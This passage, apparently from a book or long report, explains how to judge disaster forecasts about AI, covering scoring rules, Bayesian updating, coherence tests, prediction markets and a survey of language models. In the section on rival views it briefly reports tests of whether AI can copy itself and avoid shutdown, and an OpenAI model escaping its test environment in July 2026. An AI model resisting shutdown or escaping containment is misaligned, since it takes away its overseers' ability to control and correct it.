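The six predictions at the start of this section are famous partly because they were bold and did not clearly come true. Few people remember Albright's estimate of less than 1%, although it has held up better than Allison's. Rajan became famous because the crisis he warned about happened. If experts publish 100 forecasts of different disasters, each with a probability of 30%, and 30 of the disasters happen, the experts are perfectly calibrated. A journalist could still fill an article with ten false alarms from the other 70, and a filmmaker could interview ten of the people who were right and make them seem exceptionally good at forecasting.

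Even a fair sample of past forecasts would have to be large to show that the forecasters were too pessimistic. If one disaster given a 30% chance doesn't happen, that is very weak evidence of a mistake. If ten independent disasters were each given a 30% chance and none happened, that would be good evidence of too much pessimism, because it would happen only about 3% of the time if the estimates were right.

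The forecasts in the table are not independent, however. Allison was one of Lugar's 85 experts, and Perry, Garwin and Bunn were estimating nearly the same risk at nearly the same time. If a dozen specialists predict nuclear terrorism and it doesn't happen, that is closer to one failed forecast than to twelve. Likewise, if no AI disaster occurs by 2040, hundreds of forecasts will fail together, many made by people who had read each other's work.

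Successful prevention can also make a sound warning look wrong. Allison gives an example, based on an argument by the investor Warren Buffett, in which governments cut the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism from 10% to 1%. Over ten years, that would lower the chance of an attack from 65% to about 10%. After the cut, someone who believed the yearly risk had been 10% and someone who believed it had never been above 1% would both see about a 90% chance of a decade without an attack, so such a decade wouldn't show who had been right about the original risk.

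When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, evidence can sometimes show whether the warning prevented it. Investigators can look for foiled plots and near misses, or compare places that took precautions with places that did not, as with the Year 2000 bug. For AI, forecasters could check whether companies that ignored a warning had more accidents than companies that acted on it. Without such evidence, prevention is only a possible explanation, and people who issue warnings have an obvious reason to believe it.

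### How far to discount a confident forecast

Despite these problems, the past cases justify some skepticism when a prominent person says that a disaster is more likely than not. Three of the threats in the table had forecasts of about 50% or higher: nuclear terrorism, the Year 2000 bug and a biological disaster. The first two predicted disasters did not happen, and whether the third did is disputed.

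A simple way to turn such a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones:

**probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)**

If Rees was wrong, none of the three predictions was correct, and the rule gives 20%. If he was right, one was correct, and the rule gives 40%. So a reader who knew only that a well-known expert was predicting a disaster with more than 50% confidence might start between 20% and 40%. Three cases are very few, and because they are famous, the result is probably too low. Still, this range is a more reasonable starting point for judging the forecast of AI insiders who expect a major event by October 2027 than either adopting their confidence or dismissing them outright.

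The same discount should not apply to every forecast about AI. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 34% chance of a disaster in the 2030s, which is not a confident prediction. Many of the panelists have presumably heard of the Year 2000 bug and already lowered their numbers because of false alarms like it, so cutting their estimate again would count the same evidence twice.

Most of the earlier predictions were also about events that were unprecedented or enormous. No terrorist had exploded a nuclear bomb, and Rees's threshold was a million casualties. But LEAP's threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion, and faulty flight software has already killed more than 150 people in a single crash. Pinker argues that the odds are against an event that has never happened. That is a good reason to doubt that AI agents will take over the entire internet, but it is a weak argument against an AI error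 bringing down an airliner.

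## How to test a forecast before its deadline

Readers can start judging a forecast now, even though nobody can confirm that the 2030s passed without an AI disaster until the decade is over. They can check whether the forecaster's numbers are consistent with each other, and they can watch for earlier events that the forecaster should have expected.

### How much one outcome can settle

Suppose Carla gives a disaster in the 2030s an 80% chance and David gives it 10%. If the disaster happens, Carla will have given it eight times the probability David did, so a reader who had trusted them equally should favor her view by 8 to 1. If it doesn't happen, David will have given that outcome 90% and Carla 20%, so the same reader should favor his view by 4.5 to 1.

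Either result would help a reader choose between the two, but it would be little evidence of whether Carla or David is well calibrated. Even 20 outcomes are too few to judge calibration with confidence. If a well-calibrated person gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance, two should happen on average, but there is a 13% chance that four or more will. With 100 such events, ten should happen on average, and the chance that 20 or more will is only about 0.2%.

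Scoring rules turn these comparisons into grades. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

**Brier score = (p − x)²**

where *p* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower is better under both rules.

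| Forecast | Brier, disaster | Brier, no disaster | Logarithmic, disaster | Logarithmic, no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| David, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The gap between their logarithmic scores is ln 8, or 2.08, if the disaster happens and ln 4.5, or 1.50, if it doesn't. The logarithmic score therefore measures the same evidence as the odds, but people can add it up over many questions.

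Both rules are "proper", meaning forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. A rule that used the unsquared gap would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 30% would expect a gap of 0.42 after answering 30% and only 0.30 after answering zero. Under the Brier rule, answering 30% has an expected score of 0.21, and answering zero has one of 0.30.

The choice of scoring rule matters most for very unlikely disasters. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. For this reason, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, prefers the logarithmic rule for extreme risks. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in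 World Politics* that good records can mislead. In 1997, specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and other forecasters put it at 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73.

### What quiet years should change

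Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a disaster within ten years, and five years pass without one. At a constant hazard rate, each half of the decade has the same chance of passing safely, and those two chances multiply to 40%. Each is therefore the square root of 0.4, or about 63%, so the chance of a disaster in the remaining five years is 37%. In general,

**chance now = 1 − (1 − P)^(time left / full period)**

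where *P* is the original forecast.

The forecast should fall further if the forecaster was unsure of the rate, as Ben was in the earlier example. The formula for sparse records, with *k* + *a* equal to 1, lowers the 60% to 30%.

Rising exposure has the opposite effect, shifting more of the danger to the later years. If the use of AI in dangerous places doubles every four years and the harm per use stays the same, about 70% of the expected disasters fall in the second half of the decade.

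| What the forecaster believes about the rate | Ten years ahead | Five years left, after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and known | 60% | 37% |
| Constant but uncertain | 60% | 30% |
| Doubling every four years, starting level known | 60% | 48% |
| Doubling every four years, starting level uncertain | 60% | 42% |

In the third row, the yearly rate rises from 3.4% to 8.1% during the quiet years, but the chance of a disaster before the deadline still falls. A forecaster can therefore believe both that AI is becoming more dangerous and that a disaster by the deadline is less likely than it first seemed.

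A forecaster who still gives 60% halfway through the decade, with the same deadline, must have learned something alarming, such as news of a near miss, and should be able to name it. If the forecaster also pushes the deadline back, repeating the number makes sense only if they were certain of the rate of such disasters or have found new dangers. Graham Allison twice put the odds of nuclear terrorism at 51% or more, and he cited new dangers the second time.

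### Numbers that must fit together

Coherence tests check whether a set of probabilities could all be correct. The Manifold prices that made 10,000 deaths more likely than 1,000 failed such a test. The tests also apply to forecasts for different dates and to conditional forecasts. The chance of an event by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035. Someone who sees a 60% chance that AI agents will run power grids by 2035, and a 50% chance of a disaster if they do, must give a disaster at least a 30% chance overall.

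Large groups of experts can fail such tests. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Researchers who answered a narrower question, which counted only outcomes caused by humans' inability to control AI, gave a higher probability. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording probably affected their answers.

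Forecasts for several dates are harder to keep consistent. If the annual risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues compared people's longer forecasts with the ones their five-year answers implied, and the two differed by about eight percentage points on average. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little. If the same person gives 20% for five years and 30% for 25, their forecasts imply that the annual risk will fall, and it's worth asking why.

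Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast accurate. A person who gives every disaster a zero chance passes all of them.

### Does short-range skill last?

A forecaster's record on resolved questions is useful for the 2030s only if short-range skill carries over to long horizons. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly ran for one to six months. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers 2022), the tournament organizers also chose events that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance. A 34% chance of an AI disaster in the 2030s is within that range, but the same forecast for a single year is about 4%, well below it.

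The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argued that forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for measuring extreme risks. In reply, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that nobody has tested superforecasters' methods on such risks, and they expect the methods' benefit to shrink toward zero as events get rarer. But they argue that people who warn of extreme risks also rely on probabilities, even if they don't state them, because no government can prepare for every imaginable threat.

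Old long-range forecasts offer little help, partly because many were too vague to grade, as Muehlhauser found when he tried. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without explaining what would count as one. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, and the actual level was about 370. But forecasters often gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether their confidence was justified.

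Tetlock's long-range questions are the best direct evidence on long-range forecasting. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy declined with longer horizons about 2.5 times as fast as it did on proliferation.

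So it seems best to look for a good short-range record on the same subject. Someone who has forecast AI cyberattacks well for several years deserves more trust about attacks in 2035 than someone who has forecast elections well. But this evidence comes from a small study of things that change slowly, and Tetlock and colleagues admit they chose fairly easy questions and a calm period of history. AI changes much faster than nuclear programs do, so skill at forecasting it probably fades sooner. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better methods may improve forecasts only for the next one to five years.

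### Events that would separate rival views

Carla and David can learn something about their forecasts before 2040. Suppose they both consider whether an AI agent will disable a hospital's computers before 2030 without anyone telling it to attack.

| Forecaster | Chance of the hospital incident | Disaster in the 2030s, if it happens | Disaster in the 2030s, if it doesn't | Disaster overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
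| Carla | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| David | 10% | 40% | 7% | 10% |

Carla's and David's forecasts are now 70 points apart. The gap would shrink to 50 points if the incident happened and to 63 if it didn't. The incident would favor Carla's view by 5 to 1, and its absence would favor David's by 1.8 to 1.

A useful indicator has to be reasonably likely to happen as well as persuasive. An AI accident that killed 10,000 people in 2028 would change David's mind completely, but if he gives it a one-in-a-million chance, he should expect to learn almost nothing by waiting for it. Researchers use the term "value of information" for how much a forecaster should expect to change their forecast, averaged over the possible answers.

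*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to look for better forecasting questions. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The method would work equally well for smaller disasters.

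The questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because it used only some of the 75 questions, and the researchers had picked most of those for doing well in an earlier screening. Even so, it suggests that forecasting platforms could ask more useful questions. Only 7% of the platforms' AI questions were about actual harm, compared with 20% of those from the interviews.

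The most informative question was whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts will then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance and would, on average, multiply their extinction estimates by 23 if it happened. But the answer would resolve only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, and much of that figure came from one person's strong opinion. The differences between individual questions were not statistically significant, so the ranking is less reliable than the general method.

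The exercise may also have changed some minds. Several months after the main survey, seven of the superforecasters worked through 16 combinations of four events. Their average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% for the original group. Two of the seven accounted for the increase. They may have noticed that their separate answers implied a higher total, or they may have been reacting to the news.

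The Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the eight-week project, which took place in 2023 with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it.

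| Question | Skeptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI more capable than people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

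The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought humanity would be in danger soon after AI became much more capable than people.

One of their best indicators for 2030 was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The skeptics said real demonstrations would change their views more than theoretical arguments would. The escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment in July 2026 was roughly that kind of demonstration, so a follow-up survey could show whether the skeptics have changed their views as much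 as they expected to.

A dispute about disasters that kill 50 people in the 2030s should be easier to narrow, because the deadline is closer and smaller incidents of the same kind can happen first. But participants in both groups also thought it would be highly informative to see whether their peers changed their minds. If people rely on their peers that much, agreement within a group is weaker evidence than it seems.

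### Why markets struggle, and one attempted repair

Prediction markets work poorly for distant events because the money in a bet can't earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is no AI disaster by the end of 2039 costs 90 cents, which implies a 10% chance of a disaster. A trader who thinks the true chance is 5% expects to get 95 cents back. That 5.6% gain comes to about 0.4% a year over 13 years, and a savings account would probably pay more. So the trader has no reason to correct the price, even if it implies twice the true risk. An exchange could reduce this problem by paying interest on bets.

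Other effects also distort the price of a bet on a catastrophe. A financial crisis could bankrupt the exchange that owes the winnings, which makes a bet on a crisis less attractive. But someone who would lose their job in a crisis might buy the bet as insurance and pay more than its expected value. Readers can't tell from the price which effect is stronger.

Conditional markets and forecasts about policies can also confuse a policy's effects with the conditions that led to it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during Covid-19. Forecasters might expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. Similarly, traders might see a higher chance of an AI disaster if governments restrict AI, because restrictions often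 follow a scare. It is better to ask what would happen if a government imposed the policy today and everything else stayed the same. The two probabilities suggested earlier for Dario Amodei, one for slower AI development and one for faster, would need that wording too.

Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that wasn't chosen, so the usual scoring rules don't work for forecasts about it. Reciprocal scoring is meant to solve this. Organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two independent groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other group to try to forecast accurately, the best strategy is to do the same.

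In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, people randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those graded against actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. But forecasters could also coordinate on an answer that takes little effort. If three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and each expects the others to copy the first number they find online, each will score best by copying it too. Karger and colleagues argue that this danger disappears if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the work properly.

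Shared mistakes are harder to fix. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress, so members of either group could have predicted the other group's answer fairly well and still been wrong about AI. Readers can also mistake predictions about people for predictions about events, an error the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct in one of its LEAP reports.

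### When 241 language models agree

Reciprocal scoring depends on agreement between independent groups. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reported strong agreement among AI models. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers a question taken word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the survey's general question about extinction.

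| Group | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

The agreement of 241 models on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 well-informed people who had each studied the question alone, which the models almost certainly did not do. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. If the average correlation between models' errors is 0.5, the formula given earlier for trading agents implies that 241 models provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

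Two patterns are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Models that reasoned longer gave similar best guesses but higher upper limits. Kauk considers whether models are beginning to understand what AI can do, but notes that newer ones may agree more closely simply because they share more training data. Developers could test this by training a model without published estimates and asking it the same question.

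For now, the 10% is best treated as a summary of what people have written, not as a separate forecast to count alongside the surveys the models have read. The question also had no deadline and concerned extinction or something similarly permanent, so the answer can't be converted into a probability for smaller disasters in the 2030s.

### A review of one forecast

In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 1,000 people or cost $200 billion before 2032. Readers can apply the questions in the table to any other forecast.

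| Question | Answer for this forecast |
|---|---|
| What has to happen, and who could dispute it? | The sizes and the date are clear, but the exclusion for human negligence leaves room for dispute. |
| What does the past suggest? | About 8%, because none of the software failures described earlier was this large |
| Do the numbers fit together? | They fit the same site's 80% for a smaller malfunction, but not LEAP's much lower forecast for an easier threshold. |
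| Who made it, and what is their record? | Volunteers, many of them practiced, but the AI disaster questions that Metaculus has closed were easy. |
| How should it have changed since? | It should have fallen to about 34% by December 2026, unless there was alarming news. |
| What should happen before the deadline? | Probably a smaller malfunction by the end of 2028 |

The 8% comes from the formula for sparse records, with no events in 36 years, a prior weight of 1/2 and just over six years left. To reach 40%, exposure over the remaining years would have to average about ten times its level in the previous 36, if harm per use stayed the same. That could happen if companies quickly put AI in charge of dangerous equipment, but anyone who accepts the 40% should be willing to defend an increase that large.

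The last answer can be tested early. Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that a malfunction would kill 100 people or cost $1 billion before 2032. At a constant rate, that implies a 56% chance by the end of 2028, and so a 44% chance of none by then. A skeptic who gave 10% for the whole period would put the chance of none by then at 95%. If none has happened by the end of 2028, the evidence will favor the skeptic by about 2 to 1.

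The 40% therefore looks too high. Fourteen months without such a disaster lower it to 34%, and the historical record suggests a much lower figure. The forecasts of LEAP's experts imply only about 15% by the end of 2031 for an event whose criteria are easier to meet. A reader with no other information might estimate about 15%. An AI malfunction that costs $1 billion before 2029 would justify a much higher estimate.
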